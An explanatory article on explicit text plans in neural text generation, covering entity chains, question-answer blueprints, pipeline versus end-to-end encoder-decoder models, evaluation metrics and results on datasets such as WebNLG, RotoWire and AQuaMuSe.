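# Explicit text plans for inspecting and controlling encoder-decoder text generators

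## What is a text plan, and what stays hidden when a model writes without one?

A text plan is a readable sequence that sets out what a text will contain and in what order. In computer text generation, it comes between the input, such as a news article, a stack of web pages or a table of basketball statistics, and the finished text. It can be as simple as a list of names and dates (an entity chain) or as detailed as a list of questions with their answers (a blueprint). Programs that turned data into prose worked from plans for decades, but the neural networks that replaced them mostly did not. Since about 2019, researchers have been training such networks to write out a plan, hoping that people can read it, trace mistakes to it and edit it.

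### One token at a time

Most of this research uses encoder-decoder models, which are networks with two parts. The encoder takes the input, *d*, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Every token's vector can draw on all the other tokens, earlier and later. The decoder then writes the output, *s*. At each step it works from the tokens it has already produced and from a weighted mix of the encoder's vectors, which it obtains through a mechanism known as cross-attention. From these it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it and runs the decoder again, until an end marker comes up. The probability of the whole text is the product of the steps:

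p(s|d) = p(s₁|d) · p(s₂|s₁, d) · p(s₃|s₁, s₂, d) · …

Training adjusts the network so that the human-written texts in the training data get as high a probability as possible.

This procedure has no separate step for deciding content. Puduppully (2021), in *Data-to-text Generation with Neural Planning*, gives the example of a weather forecast for Halifax, Nova Scotia. The tables hold a week of daily values and a day of hourly ones. Of these, the published forecast gives the sky conditions, the chance of showers, a southwest wind of 30 km/h gusting to 50 and a high of 21°C, in that order. An encoder-decoder model trained on forecasts could produce the same text, but it would never hold a list of the chosen values. After the wind speed, the decoder might give "High" a large probability and "Humidex" a small one. Choosing "High" would fix the next fact, its place and its first word in a single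 step. Omissions leave even less of a trace, since no step selects a token for the missing value.

The choices are somewhere in the vectors, but nobody can read them off directly. Narayan, Maynez and colleagues (2022) write in *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint* that this makes it hard to examine a model's decisions or trace an error to a particular component. In one of their examples, LongT5, an encoder-decoder model for long inputs, summarised an episode of the crime series *CSI* from its transcript, without a plan. In the human summary, a couple on the brink of divorce has died, and the evidence seems to point to their dog. In LongT5's version, a husband and wife are dead, suspicion falls on the wife's ex-boyfriend, and then evidence points increasingly to the husband, who is one of the victims. We can't tell from the summary alone whether the model picked the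 wrong material or picked the right material and garbled the wording.

### The pipeline that came before

Older systems kept these jobs separate. In the architecture Ehud Reiter and Robert Dale set out in 2000, each module passes its output to the next. *Neural data-to-text generation* (Castro Ferreira, van der Lee and colleagues, 2019) applies a version of it to three facts about the Italian football manager Massimo Drago: he manages AC Cesena, one of his clubs was SSD Potenza Calcio, and another was Calcio Catania.

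1. **Content selection** decides what to say. Here the task demands all three facts, so there is nothing to drop. In the Halifax forecast, this step would keep the day's high and leave out most of the hourly figures.
2. **Ordering** puts the facts in sequence: club, club, manager.
3. **Sentence planning** gives the two clubs one sentence and the manager's job another. It also picks phrases, such as "play for the club", and ways to refer to people: the full name first, then "his" and "He".
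4. **Realisation** handles the grammar. "Play" becomes "played", and the last sentence comes out as "He is currently managing AC Cesena."

A person can print the result of every step. If the text opens with Cesena when it should open with the clubs, the fault lies in the ordering step. However, an early mistake damages everything after it, and developers often built the modules by hand with subject experts, so they had to redo much of the work for each new subject. Neural "end-to-end" models, which learn from examples to turn input directly into text, removed most of that labour, but they also removed the intermediate results that a person could print.

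### Writing the plan into the model

The planning research tries to get the readable step back without the handwork. Call the plan *b*. A model that produces a plan and then a text splits its task in two:

p(b, s|d) = p(b|d) · p(s|b, d)

The first factor is the probability of the plan given the input, and the second is the probability of the text given the input and the plan. This factorization follows from the chain rule of probability and holds for any *b*, so it does not by itself guarantee quality.

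A text plan changes what a reader can see. Suppose a forecast has two possible plans, wind before temperature (probability 0.7) and temperature before wind (0.3), and a certain text has probability 0.2 under the first and 0.01 under the second. The total probability of the text is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.143. A model without a plan gives only this total, while a planning model first chooses one of the two orders and prints it. Because there are far too many possible plans to sum over, real systems search for one good plan and write from that.

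The *d* in the second factor matters because it gives the decoder access to the input as well as the plan. A strict pipeline would use p(s|b), where the text depends only on the plan. Narayan and colleagues considered this and decided against it because their automatically made training plans could be wrong or incomplete, and the errors would carry over into the text. With access to the input, the decoder can recover a fact that the plan missed, but it can also bypass the plan. A plan printed above a text is therefore not automatically the cause of what the text contains. Testing this requires changing the plan while holding the input fixed, then checking whether the text follows the new plan. The first factor remains opaque because a plan shows which facts were selected without explaining why.

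### How researchers score the results

Several of the scores below combine precision (P, the share of the output's content that is correct) with recall (R, the share of the expected content that appears in the output). The usual combination is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both precision and recall are high.

ROUGE measures how many words a text shares with a reference that a person wrote for the same input. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. RougeLSum does the same but treats line breaks as sentence boundaries. If the reference has "Thomas scored 23 points" and the output has "Thomas scored 20 points", three of the four words match and the score is 0.75, although the only number is wrong. BLEU, which is common in generation from data, counts shared runs of one to four words and penalises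 short outputs, but it can also give a high score to a text with a wrong fact.

Faithfulness needs a comparison with the input. The usual tool is an entailment model, a network trained to judge whether one passage supports another. Narayan and colleagues run it on each sentence of the output and average the verdicts:

F(s) = (1/n) · Σ E(d, sᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of sentences, and E is 1 if the model gives a probability of support above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A summary with three supported sentences out of four scores 0.75, or 75 on the percentage scale. On an existing collection of rated summaries, these verdicts correlated well with human judgements of faithfulness (a rank correlation of 0.774).

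Even so, the scores are hard to compare across datasets. LongT5 without a plan gets 82.5 on answers drawn from web pages and 8.4 on summaries of television episodes. Much of that gap must be real, since the second task is far harder. Some of it is probably scoring error, because the transcripts convey the plot indirectly, through conversation, and the entailment model processes a long input in chunks and counts only the best chunk's score. A true sentence that combines facts from two chunks can therefore score low.

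Question-answering F1 measures whether a reader could get particular facts from the text. A question-answering model reads the output and answers a fixed question, and F1 scores the word overlap between its answer and the expected one. If the expected answer is "Ford" and the model answers "Ford Motor Company", precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5. When the questions are made from the reference text, the average F1 measures informativeness. Informativeness scores can be much lower than ROUGE scores. On the television episodes, LongT5 scores 31.2 on RougeLSum and 7.6 on informativeness.

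When the questions come from the model's own plan, the same calculation measures grounding, the degree to which the text follows the plan. A text can be grounded without being faithful to the input. If the plan gives 2005 as the year of a car's launch and the text repeats it, grounding is perfect even if the input gives 2004.

Entity F1 compares the names, dates and numbers in the output with those in the reference, while entity precision checks them against the input. If an output names Grissom and Nick where the reference names Grissom and Catherine, its entity F1 is 0.5, but its entity precision is 1 if both men appear in the transcript. Neither score penalizes an output for giving a real name the wrong role, such as calling the murdered husband the suspect.

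Reports on sports games have their own measures, which rely on a program that extracts facts such as (Jeff Teague, 20, points) from the text. Relation generation is the share of these facts that the input table contains. Content selection is their precision and recall against the facts in the human report. Content ordering compares the two sequences of facts by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. If two neighbours in a sequence of three facts are swapped, that counts as one edit, and the score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The extractor makes mistakes. Puduppully reports that a retrained version has 94% accuracy and finds about 80% of the available facts, so very small differences between systems may not be reliable.

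### The datasets

Eight collections of paired inputs and texts recur in this research.

| Dataset | Input | Text to produce |
|---|---|---|
| XSum | A BBC news article | A one-sentence summary |
| CNN/DailyMail | A news article | The highlights published with it, usually three or four sentences |
| AQuaMuSe | A search query and about six web documents, some 13,000 words in all | A long-form answer from Wikipedia, about 114 words |
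| WikiCatSum | Web pages about a film, company or animal, some 7,500 words | The opening section of the Wikipedia article, about 116 words |
| SummScreen | The transcript of a television episode, about 8,000 words in the commonly used "FD" part | A recap by fans, about 127 words |
| SQuALITY | A short story and a question about it | A summary that answers the question, by a hired writer |
| RotoWire | The statistics of an NBA basketball game, 628 records on average | A journalist's report, about 337 words |
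| WebNLG | One to seven facts, each a subject, a relation and an object | A few sentences at most, stating all of them |

The datasets differ greatly in how much content selection and rewording they require. WebNLG requires no content selection, whereas RotoWire is largely a content selection task. In AQuaMuSe, a model can copy much of its answer, since only 31% of the four-word sequences in the answers are absent from the source, compared with 98% in SummScreen.

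### Encoder-decoder models in 2026

Today's chatbots run on decoder-only models, in which a single network takes the input and continues it. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes encoder-decoder models as largely displaced for general tasks but still useful where input and output are clearly separate, as in some structured transformations.

Google has continued to develop encoder-decoder models by converting decoder-only ones. In *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) built the T5Gemma models from Gemma 2. They copied its weights into both an encoder and a decoder, let the encoder's tokens attend in both directions, added cross-attention and trained the result further. In December 2025, Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues followed with *T5Gemma 2*, which started from Gemma 3 and added support for images and inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. They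 reported better results than Gemma 3 on most capabilities after light tuning. The comparison slightly favors T5Gemma 2, because its "1B-1B" model has about twice as many parameters as the 1B Gemma 3 model, excluding word embeddings. In its *T5Gemma 2* announcement, Google offers only pretrained models, which developers must tune for their own tasks.

The decline of encoder-decoders does not seem to reflect a basic weakness. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared both designs, trained from scratch at sizes from 150 million to 8 billion parameters. The decoder-only models were clearly ahead after pretraining. After instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as requests), the encoder-decoders matched or beat them and ran faster. Letting the decoder-only models attend in both directions over the input also improved them greatly, which suggests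 that part of the difference comes from how a model attends to its input rather than from having a separate encoder and decoder.

Methods for using plans mostly carry over to decoder-only models. The factorisation holds for either design, and a decoder-only model can write a plan before its text or continue from a plan that a person supplies. Findings about how strongly the text depends on the plan are less certain to transfer, because the two designs attend to the plan differently. In a standard encoder-decoder, the plan and the input reach the decoder through separate attention mechanisms, each with its own set of attention weights. In a decoder-only model they share one set, so more weight on the input means less on the plan. T5Gemma 2 falls between the two designs because its decoder merges the two mechanisms into one.

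Training may well matter more than architecture. The planning studies mostly fine-tune models of moderate size on thousands of examples with plans attached, while people usually just prompt a large decoder-only model. Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, compared fine-tuned and prompted models on WebNLG and a related dataset, without plans. Only the encoder-decoders were fine-tuned, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture. In a hand-checked sample of 110 outputs from each model, T5-large, a fine-tuned encoder-decoder, left out at least one fact in 11 outputs, while Nemotron-3-Ultra, a prompted model, did so in one. Nemotron's more common fault, found in nine outputs, was adding plausible content that the input did not support. A plan that guards against dropped facts would therefore have corrected almost none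 of Nemotron's errors.

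## What happened when planning was separated from wording in generation from data?

In 2019, neural generators often dropped facts. WebNLG was convenient for studying this because it requires no content selection, so any missing or added fact is an error. In *Step-by-Step*, Moryossef, Goldberg and Dagan (2019) built a strong end-to-end network and checked its output by hand against 440 input facts. The network left out 41 of them, got the relation wrong in 39, and repeated or invented another 29. They suspected that the network had too much to do at once, so they used an ordinary program to order and group the facts and the network only to word them.

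### One set of facts, two plans

Moryossef and colleagues count 12 possible structures for a text that expresses just two WebNLG facts, or triples, such as (John, birthPlace, London) and (John, employer, IBM). A writer can put either fact first, state each fact starting with either of its entities ("John works for IBM" or "IBM employs John"), and use one sentence or two.

Their plans specify all of these choices. A plan is a sequence of sentence plans, each a small tree with entities as nodes and relations as branches. One example input has four facts about the dish bionico: its country is Mexico, its region is Jalisco, one ingredient is granola, and its course is dessert. Here are two of the plans for these facts, with the sentences the network generated from them.

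| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence plan | Bionico → country [Mexico] → region [Jalisco] | Bionico → ingredient [Granola] → course [Dessert] |
| Resulting sentence | "Bionico is a food found in the Mexico region Jalisco." | "Bionico contains Granola and is served as a Dessert." |
| Second sentence plan | Dessert ← course [Bionico → ingredient [Granola]] | Bionico → region [Jalisco] → country [Mexico] |
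| Resulting sentence | "The Dessert Bionico requires Granola as an ingredient." | "Bionico is a food found in the region of Jalisco, Mexico" |

A right arrow keeps the relation in its original direction, and a left arrow reverses it, which is why one sentence starts with "The Dessert". Both plans contain the same four facts, but plan A starts with where the dish comes from and plan B with its ingredients. The clumsy phrase "the Mexico region Jalisco" comes from the network, since the plan behind it is correct.

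To find a plan, the program lists every way of dividing the facts among sentences and every order in which each sentence could run through its share. Every plan on the list contains each fact exactly once, so this step cannot lose or invent anything. The program then picks the plan with the highest score:

score = P(directions) · P(number of reversals) · P(sentence sizes) · P(sequence of relations)

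The probabilities come from counts in the training data. The relation "manager", for example, appears in reverse ("is managed by") 68% of the time. The third factor covers choices such as splitting seven facts into sentences of three, two and two. The last factor favours placing related facts, such as a birthplace and a birth date, side by side so that the network can merge them into one phrase.

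WebNLG doesn't include text plans that could be counted or used for training, so the researchers had to recover them from the human-written texts. Their software looked for the input's entities in each text, allowing for small differences in spelling, and searched for a plan with the same sentence breaks and order of entities. If it couldn't find an entity, it still accepted the match as long as the entity had appeared earlier in the plan, since the writer had probably used a pronoun. This produced plans for 13,828 of the 18,102 training texts, or 76%.

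They then trained a standard neural translation system on these pairs, with plans as the source language. It translates one sentence plan at a time, copies names from the plan and does not receive the original triples. This strict pipeline, p(s|b), is relatively safe here because the plan contains all the information needed for the text.

On the same 440 facts, omissions fell from 41 to 6, wrong relations from 39 to 17, and repeated or invented facts from 29 to 3. The first author marked the errors without knowing which system had produced each text. BLEU rose only from 46.5 to 47.4, so anyone relying on it would have missed most of the improvement. Crowd workers rated the two systems about equally fluent. They preferred the human texts to the planned ones, which is unsurprising because the planned system used no pronouns and repeated full names in successive sentences.

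The network also followed its plans closely, at least in domains seen in training. Given the top-scoring plans, 98.9% of its sentences contained every planned entity, and all of those kept the planned order. In one exception from the same paper, a third bionico plan puts Mexico before granola, but the sentence written from it puts Mexico last. In domains absent from the training data, only 66.7% of the sentences contained every entity. The plans were still complete there, but the network could not word them reliably.

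A plan also makes the output easier to check. In a follow-up paper, *Improving Quality and Efficiency in Plan-based Neural Data-to-Text Generation*, Moryossef, Dagan and Goldberg (2019) had the network produce five versions of each sentence and kept one that mentioned the same entities as the plan, in the same order. If none matched, the system tried another plan. Omissions and additions fell to zero. Fourteen wrong relations remained because the check compares only names. For example, a sentence stating that someone owns a club would pass even if the relation in the plan was that he manages it.

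### When the planner has to choose

Basketball reports are a harder test. The journalists who wrote the RotoWire reports left out most of each game's records, so a planner that keeps every record is unsuitable. In *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning*, Puduppully, Dong and Lapata (2018) used a neural planner that compares each record with the others, since the importance of one player's points depends on what everyone else did. The planner then selects records one at a time and predicts when to stop. A second network reads the selected records in order and writes the report, copying names and numbers where it can. For a game between Boston and Indiana, the plan begins with the records for Boston, Celtics, 105, Indiana, Pacers and 99, which are enough to write an opening sentence giving the result.

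The training plans came from an extraction program that finds facts in the journalists' reports and lists them in order of appearance. The table compares the resulting system with the best earlier encoder-decoder, which Sam Wiseman and colleagues published with the dataset in 2017.

| Measure on RotoWire | Without a plan | With a record plan |
|---|---|---|
| Correct facts per report | 23.7 | 34.3 |
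| Share of stated facts that the table supports | 74.8% | 87.5% |
| Content selection, precision | 29.5% | 34.2% |
| Content selection, recall | 36.2% | 51.2% |
| Content ordering | 15.4% | 18.6% |
| BLEU | 14.2 | 16.5 |

The gain in supported facts was large, although about one stated fact in eight was still wrong. A simple template system scored 99.9% on that measure but only 8.5 BLEU. The ordering score barely changed, which is disappointing for a planner. The comparison may also slightly favor the planned system, because the same extraction method supplied its training plans and scored its output.

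Plans made of single records need an accurate extractor with broad coverage, and Puduppully later pointed out that many subjects don't have one. This was one motive for later work on plans held as hidden variables and on coarser, paragraph-by-paragraph plans, which Puduppully and Lapata (2021) proposed in *Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning*.

### Can a network pick up sentence planning from examples?

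Separating planning from wording would be unnecessary if an end-to-end network learned to plan by itself, given enough data. Reed, Oraby and Walker (2018), in *Can Neural Generators for Dialogue Learn Sentence Planning and Discourse Structuring?*, tested whether a recurrent encoder-decoder could do this for restaurant descriptions. For two of their three experiments, a rule-based generator produced more than 60,000 training examples, so they knew exactly which planning operations the network had seen.

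One of these operations was merging, in which the text states a value once if a restaurant's price and rating share it, as in "a high rating and cost". The training texts did this whenever both values were low or both were average. They also included restaurants with a high price or a high rating, but never both. A network that had learned the general rule would also have merged two high values. Without extra help, the network did this in none of 288 test cases and produced phrases like "high cost and cost".

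The network had learned more than its 29% accuracy over all 408 test cases suggests. The 120 cases without two highs also make up 29% of the total, so it must have got nearly all of those right. It had learned to merge the values it had seen merged, but not the rule.

Reed and colleagues then added a single token to the input, set to 1 when the text should merge the two values and 0 when it should not. Accuracy on the two highs rose from 0% to 98%. A token naming the value to merge reached only 9%, which surprised them. The single token helps because the network no longer has to determine whether to merge the values. Another program must detect that they are equal, and the network only has to generate the text accordingly. Moryossef's system divides the work in the same way, but on a much larger scale.

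Their result on sentence counts proves less. Without a token, the network matched the reference text's number of sentences in 22% of cases. With a token giving the number, it got 396 out of 398 right. The first network received no information about the reference's sentence count, so the 22% is little evidence about its ability to plan. The token does let people control the count, within limits. When the researchers requested every possible count for 31 inputs, accuracy fell to 84%, and all the errors came from requests to give each attribute its own sentence, which was rare in training.

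The third operation was contrast, as in "it is cheap, but the service is poor". On 500 inputs that allowed a contrast, the network attempted one 13 times without a token and 422 times with a token. About three quarters of those 422 attempts were correct. PlanGen, the model in *Plan-then-Generate* (2021), later applied the same idea to the order of the content.

### How far do early errors spread?

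The main objection to pipelines is that early mistakes carry over into later steps. Castro Ferreira and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this because they inspected the output between steps. In their pipeline, neural networks order the triples, group them into sentences and choose the wording, and rules handle the final grammar. They trained the networks on a version of WebNLG annotated with the intermediate results.

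The researchers built the pipeline with a GRU, which reads its input one token at a time, and with a Transformer, the design behind today's language models. For comparison, they trained end-to-end versions of both, plus a crude pipeline that always makes the most frequent choice in the training data. Two of them then checked 75 texts from each system. The table's middle columns give the share of cases that still had all their facts at each stage.

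| System | BLEU, seen / unseen domains | All facts after ordering | After grouping | In the final text | Texts with added facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU pipeline | 55.8 / 38.6 | 77% | 73% | 67% | 1% |
| Transformer pipeline | 56.4 / 38.9 | 75% | 69% | 68% | 8% |
| Most-frequent-choice pipeline | 44.8 / 41.1 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 1% |
| GRU end-to-end | 57.2 / 6.3 | – | – | 47% | 41% |
| Transformer end-to-end | 50.8 / 5.9 | – | – | 39% | 53% |

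Errors carry over from one pipeline step to the next. A third of the GRU pipeline's texts were incomplete, and most of those had already lost a fact in the first step. Each later step receives only the previous step's output, so it could not restore the fact. But the end-to-end GRU, which has no intermediate steps, lost facts in more than half of its texts and added some in 41%.

Losing facts at the planning stage is also avoidable. The neural ordering step generates its list of relations token by token, so it can skip one. The crude pipeline only rearranges the triples it receives. It lost none in the first two steps and finished with slightly more complete texts than the neural pipelines, though the difference was only five or six texts out of 75. Moryossef's planner is protected from dropping facts in the same way. UPF-FORGe, which uses hand-written grammar rules, appears to be protected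 too, since it expressed all the facts in 91% of its texts, the best result in the comparison.

A plan that includes every fact can still lead to errors in the text, as Moryossef's follow-up shows. The original planner took about 250 seconds to plan seven facts, because the number of possible plans grows rapidly with the number of facts. A learned planner cut this to 0.0025 seconds while still guaranteeing that every fact was in the plan. But wrong relations in the text rose from 14 to 30 out of 440. Both planners passed on the same facts, so the learned one presumably arranged them in ways that were harder for the network to put into words correctly.

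No such guarantee is possible when the planner has to select which facts to include. Puduppully and colleagues measured the effect of planning errors by replacing their predicted plans with plans extracted from the journalists' reports. On the development games, the ordering score rose from 18.6% to 78.5% and BLEU from 16.2 to 24.1, but the share of supported facts rose only from 87.5% to 89.2%. So most of the mismatch in content and order came from the planner, while most of the false statements seem to have arisen during the writing. The planning errors are probably less serious than these numbers suggest, since a planner that picks different facts from the journalist hasn't necessarily picked bad ones.

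### Unfamiliar subjects

Five of WebNLG's 15 domains appear only in the test data, and the end-to-end models did very poorly on them. One input described Ace Wilder, a solo singer and songwriter born in Sweden in 1982. The GRU pipeline wrote "Ace Wilder, born in Sweden, performs as Songwriter", which leaves out two of the four facts. The end-to-end Transformer wrote instead about a test pilot called Elliot See, who was born in Dallas and died in St. Louis.

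The results don't support crediting learned planning for this difference. In unseen domains, the GRU's ordering step matched a human order 10% of the time, compared with 35% for random ordering. The pipeline that made all its choices at random also had the best BLEU score there, at 41.5. The pipelines probably held up better because they simply printed the name of an unfamiliar entity, which at least kept the text on the right subject.

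The human ratings are mixed too. On a seven-point scale for how clearly the text expressed the data, the GRU pipeline scored 4.67 in unseen domains, compared with 3.03 for its end-to-end counterpart. The two Transformer systems did not differ significantly, with 3.64 for the pipeline and 3.81 for the end-to-end model.

### What pretraining changed

Within a year, systems with a separate planner had largely lost their advantage on unfamiliar subjects. In *Text-to-Text Pre-Training for Data-to-Text Tasks*, Kale and Rastogi (2020) took T5, an encoder-decoder already trained on large amounts of web text, and fine-tuned it on WebNLG without any plan. T5-Large scored 52.8 BLEU in unseen domains, against 38.9 for the Transformer pipeline and 34.4 for Moryossef's original system. Human raters judged 90% of its texts in those domains accurate, compared with 66% for DualEnc, a leading system with a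 separate planner. In seen domains the gap was much smaller, 92% to 89%.

The planned systems in this comparison lacked T5's pretraining, so the result doesn't show that planning had become useless. Combining planning with T5 worked well. The best English system in the 2020 WebNLG competition, from Amazon AI Shanghai, first turned the triples into a plan and then had T5 write the text, according to *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs* (2023).

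With larger models, planning makes little visible difference on this dataset. In *Are Multi-Agents the new Pipeline Architecture for Data-to-Text Systems?* (Osuji, Timoney and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 ordered the facts, grouped them and wrote the text in separate steps, with an automatic check and a chance to revise after each one. Three of the researchers rated 100 texts per system without knowing which system wrote them. The staged version scored 6.98 out of 7 for leaving nothing out, and GPT-4.1 writing directly from the data scored 6.97. An older pipeline, which used smaller fine-tuned models for ordering and grouping and GPT-4 for the wording, scored 6.39, so early errors may still matter when the first steps are weak.

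With scores this close to the maximum, WebNLG can no longer show whether planning helps a strong model. The test texts may also have been in GPT-4.1's training data, which would probably help the direct version more. Developers still separate planning from wording when a system has to decide what to report. *EpiNarrate* (2026), which writes reports from epidemic projections, selects its facts before writing and uses a fixed grammar to rule out invalid comparisons.

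## What can a plan consist of, and where do training plans come from?

A model needs example plans to learn planning, but summarisation datasets contain only inputs and outputs. For RotoWire and WebNLG, researchers recovered plans by matching the reference texts against the facts in the input. A news article or a television transcript has no such list of facts, so researchers use the reference text alone. A program extracts a plan *b* from the human-written reference text *s*, which turns each training pair of input and text (*d*, *s*) into a triple (*d*, *b*, *s*).

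A plan made this way records what the writer wrote but not why, and it can contain only what the extraction program is built to extract. Mistakes in the reference text can also end up in the plan.

### Entity chains

In *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021) introduced FROST, a summariser that plans with entity chains. They made each training chain from a reference summary, using a tagger to find names and search patterns to find dates and numbers. The chain lists these in order of appearance, with a marker between sentences.

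One reference summary describes the Disney film *Frozen* in two sentences. This is its chain, with a slash in place of the sentence marker:

Frozen, Disney / Princess Anna, Kristoff, Snow Queen Elsa

A reader can tell from this which characters the summary will mention, in what order, and where the first sentence ends. But most of the content is missing. The first sentence is about the film's message, that people should embrace their true nature, which the chain omits. In the second, Anna and Kristoff look for Elsa, Anna's sister, to break her spell. The chain doesn't show that the two are sisters, who is looking for whom, or why. The summary also mentions a reindeer, which isn't in the chain because the summary doesn't name it.

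Some chains are empty because the summary contains no entities. This is true of about 6% of the one-sentence summaries in XSum, which contain 2.8 entities on average. It almost never happens in CNN/DailyMail, whose longer summaries contain 7.6 on average.

Entity chains also inherit unsupported details from the reference summaries. Every entity in the chain appears in the article in only about 62,700 of XSum's 204,000 training examples. Some of the others contain sound inferences or background knowledge. In one example, however, the reference summary mentions a footballer's two-year contract, and the article doesn't contain that number. A model trained on many such chains learns to plan details that aren't in its input.

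Because software can make entity chains for any text, Narayan and colleagues could also teach planning during pretraining, before training the model on human-written summaries. They started from PEGASUS, an encoder-decoder model that learns to summarise by filling gaps. Software removes up to five important sentences from a web page or news article, and the model writes them from what is left. A sentence counts as important if it shares many words with the rest of the document. FROST's pretraining also requires the model to write the entity chain of the missing sentences before the sentences themselves.

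To test this, the researchers pretrained three smaller models for 1.5 million steps each and fine-tuned them on XSum. The first was pretrained only to fill gaps, the second to write chains throughout, and the third to write chains after the first million steps. Pretraining with chains improved the choice and order of entities in the summaries without a significant loss in ROUGE, and introducing chains late worked best.

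In the larger model, planning raised entity F1 on XSum from 53.5 to 54.6 when it began at fine-tuning, and to 55.5 when it began during pretraining. On CNN/DailyMail, planning at fine-tuning raised the score from 49.9 to 53.2, and starting during pretraining added almost nothing more. The extra 0.9 points on XSum may come partly from longer training, because the model that began planning during pretraining also had a million more training steps.

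### Questions under discussion

Narayan and colleagues drew on a linguistic theory called Questions Under Discussion (QUD) for their blueprints. The theory treats every statement in a text as the answer to a question, which the writer usually leaves unstated. *Information Structure* (Roberts, 2012) describes conversation as a game in which the participants keep track of the open questions, and a remark is relevant if it addresses the current one.

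Riester, in *Constructing QUD trees*, applies the idea to a five-sentence story about a man called Max. The questions, in italics, form a tree:

- *What is the way things are?* Max had a lovely evening.
  - *What did Max do on that lovely evening?* He had a great meal, and he won a dancing competition.
    - *What did Max eat during his meal?* He ate salmon, and he devoured cheese.

Unlike a plain list of the five facts, the tree shows that the salmon belongs to the meal and the meal to the lovely evening.

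People could invent many questions for any sentence, so Riester restricts them. The sentence has to answer the question, and an unstated question may use only material already introduced in the text. After the opening sentence about Max, a reader could wonder what he did that evening. "What did Max win?" would break the second rule, because winning has not yet come up in the story.

Even with such rules, people often choose different questions. *A Survey of QUD Models for Discourse Processing* (Fu, 2025) cites a study in which two trained annotators reached only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). *Discourse Analysis via Questions and Answers* (Ko, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used a simpler structure, in which each sentence answers a question raised by a single earlier sentence. Language models of the time struggled to generate questions that met all the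 theory's constraints, according to *QUDEVAL* (Wu, Mangla and colleagues, 2023), which collected detailed ratings of 2,190 machine-generated questions.

### From 18 questions to four

Blueprints still treat a text as a series of answers, but they drop the tree structure. Narayan and colleagues illustrate their method with a two-sentence AQuaMuSe text about the Shelby Mustang, a sports car.

The software first marks every name and simple noun phrase in the text as a possible answer. It then generates a question for each one, using a version of T5 trained on a reading-comprehension dataset to produce questions from answers. This gives 18 question-answer pairs, many of them near duplicates.

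In the round-trip check, a question-answering model answers each question from the text, and the software discards the pair if the new answer differs from the original. The generator had paired "What was the final year that Shelby American built the Mustang?" with 1970, but the right answer is 1968. Another pair gave the event that led to the car's revival only as "the introduction", leaving out what was introduced. Removing these two pairs leaves 16.

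Next, the software splits the text into propositions, which are pieces that each make a single claim. It cuts crudely, at punctuation and at words such as "and", "that" and "by". The rheme filter then keeps one pair per proposition. In linguistics, the rheme is the new information in a sentence, which usually comes after what the reader already knows. The filter therefore picks the pair whose answer is furthest to the right, and takes the longest answer if there is a tie. The text gives Ford's years of production before the name "Ford", so the filter keeps the question with the answer "Ford" rather than the one with the answer "1969". This leaves six pairs.

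The coverage filter then removes overlap between these six pairs. It keeps the pair that shares the most words with the text, crosses those words off, and repeats until no remaining pair matches any of the words left. For example, two pairs link Shelby American to the years 1965 to 1968, and the filter keeps only one. The software then sorts the four kept pairs by where their answers appear in the text.

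| Claim in the text | Candidate pairs | After round-trip check | Pair chosen by the rheme filter | Place in the final plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car is a high-performance version of the Ford Mustang | 7 | 7 | The Ford Mustang: "The Shelby Mustang is a high performance variant of what?" | Removed |
| Shelby American built it | 1 | 1 | Shelby American: "Who built the Shelby Mustang from 1965 to 1968?" | Removed |
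| This was from 1965 to 1968 | 1 | 1 | 1965 to 1968: "During what years was the Shelby Mustang built by Shelby American?" | 2 |
| Ford built it from 1969 to 1970 | 3 | 2 | Ford: "Who built the Shelby Mustang from 1969 to 1970?" | 1 |
| The fifth-generation Mustang came out in 2005 | 4 | 3 | 2005: "In what year was the fifth generation of the Ford Mustang introduced?" | 3 |
| The Shelby name returned on a new model, which Ford designed and built | 2 | 2 | A new high-performance model: "What was the Shelby Mustang revived as?" | 4 |

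The final plan has several faults. It omits the question of what a Shelby Mustang is, although the text begins with the answer. No other surviving pair contains the word "variant", so the published coverage rule should have kept that question. The software presumably used a stricter cutoff. The plan also puts Ford's years before Shelby American's, which reverses their order in the text. The software probably matched the answer "Ford" to the first "Ford" in the text, which is part of "Ford Mustang". None of the 18 candidates covers the statement that Ford designed and built the revived car.

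Blueprint questions differ from those in QUD theory. The plan opens with "Who built the Shelby Mustang from 1969 to 1970?", which breaks Riester's rule because a reader starting the text knows nothing about those years. Much of a blueprint's information is therefore in its questions. Fu's QUD analysis of a text about fructose includes the question "What is the problem with fructose?" The sentence that answers it states that too much fructose can cause stomach ache and diarrhoea, and the question shows why that sentence is there. A blueprint generator starts from the noun phrases in the answer, so it would more likely produce a question about what too much fructose can lead to, which mostly rephrases the sentence. Narayan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't implement any particular version of QUD theory.

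### Do the filters and the order matter?

Narayan and colleagues tested these choices on AQuaMuSe with a model that writes the whole blueprint before the text. The table gives RougeLSum scores on the validation data, and the last four rows are variants of the answer-first plan.

| Training plan | Summary | Blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Question before answer | 48.75 | 39.06 |
| Answer before question | 50.86 | 39.95 |
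| Pairs in random order | 50.79 | 36.08 |
| No rheme filter | 47.16 | 40.70 |
| No coverage filter | 47.02 | 41.37 |
| Neither filter | 18.05 | 42.54 |

Dropping one filter lowers the summary's score by almost four points. Dropping both lowers it to 18.05, even though the blueprint then gets its best score. This is probably because the model can write at most 512 tokens, and an unfiltered list of questions leaves too little room for the summary. If so, the 18.05 is weak evidence of how useful the extra questions would be in a model with a higher output limit.

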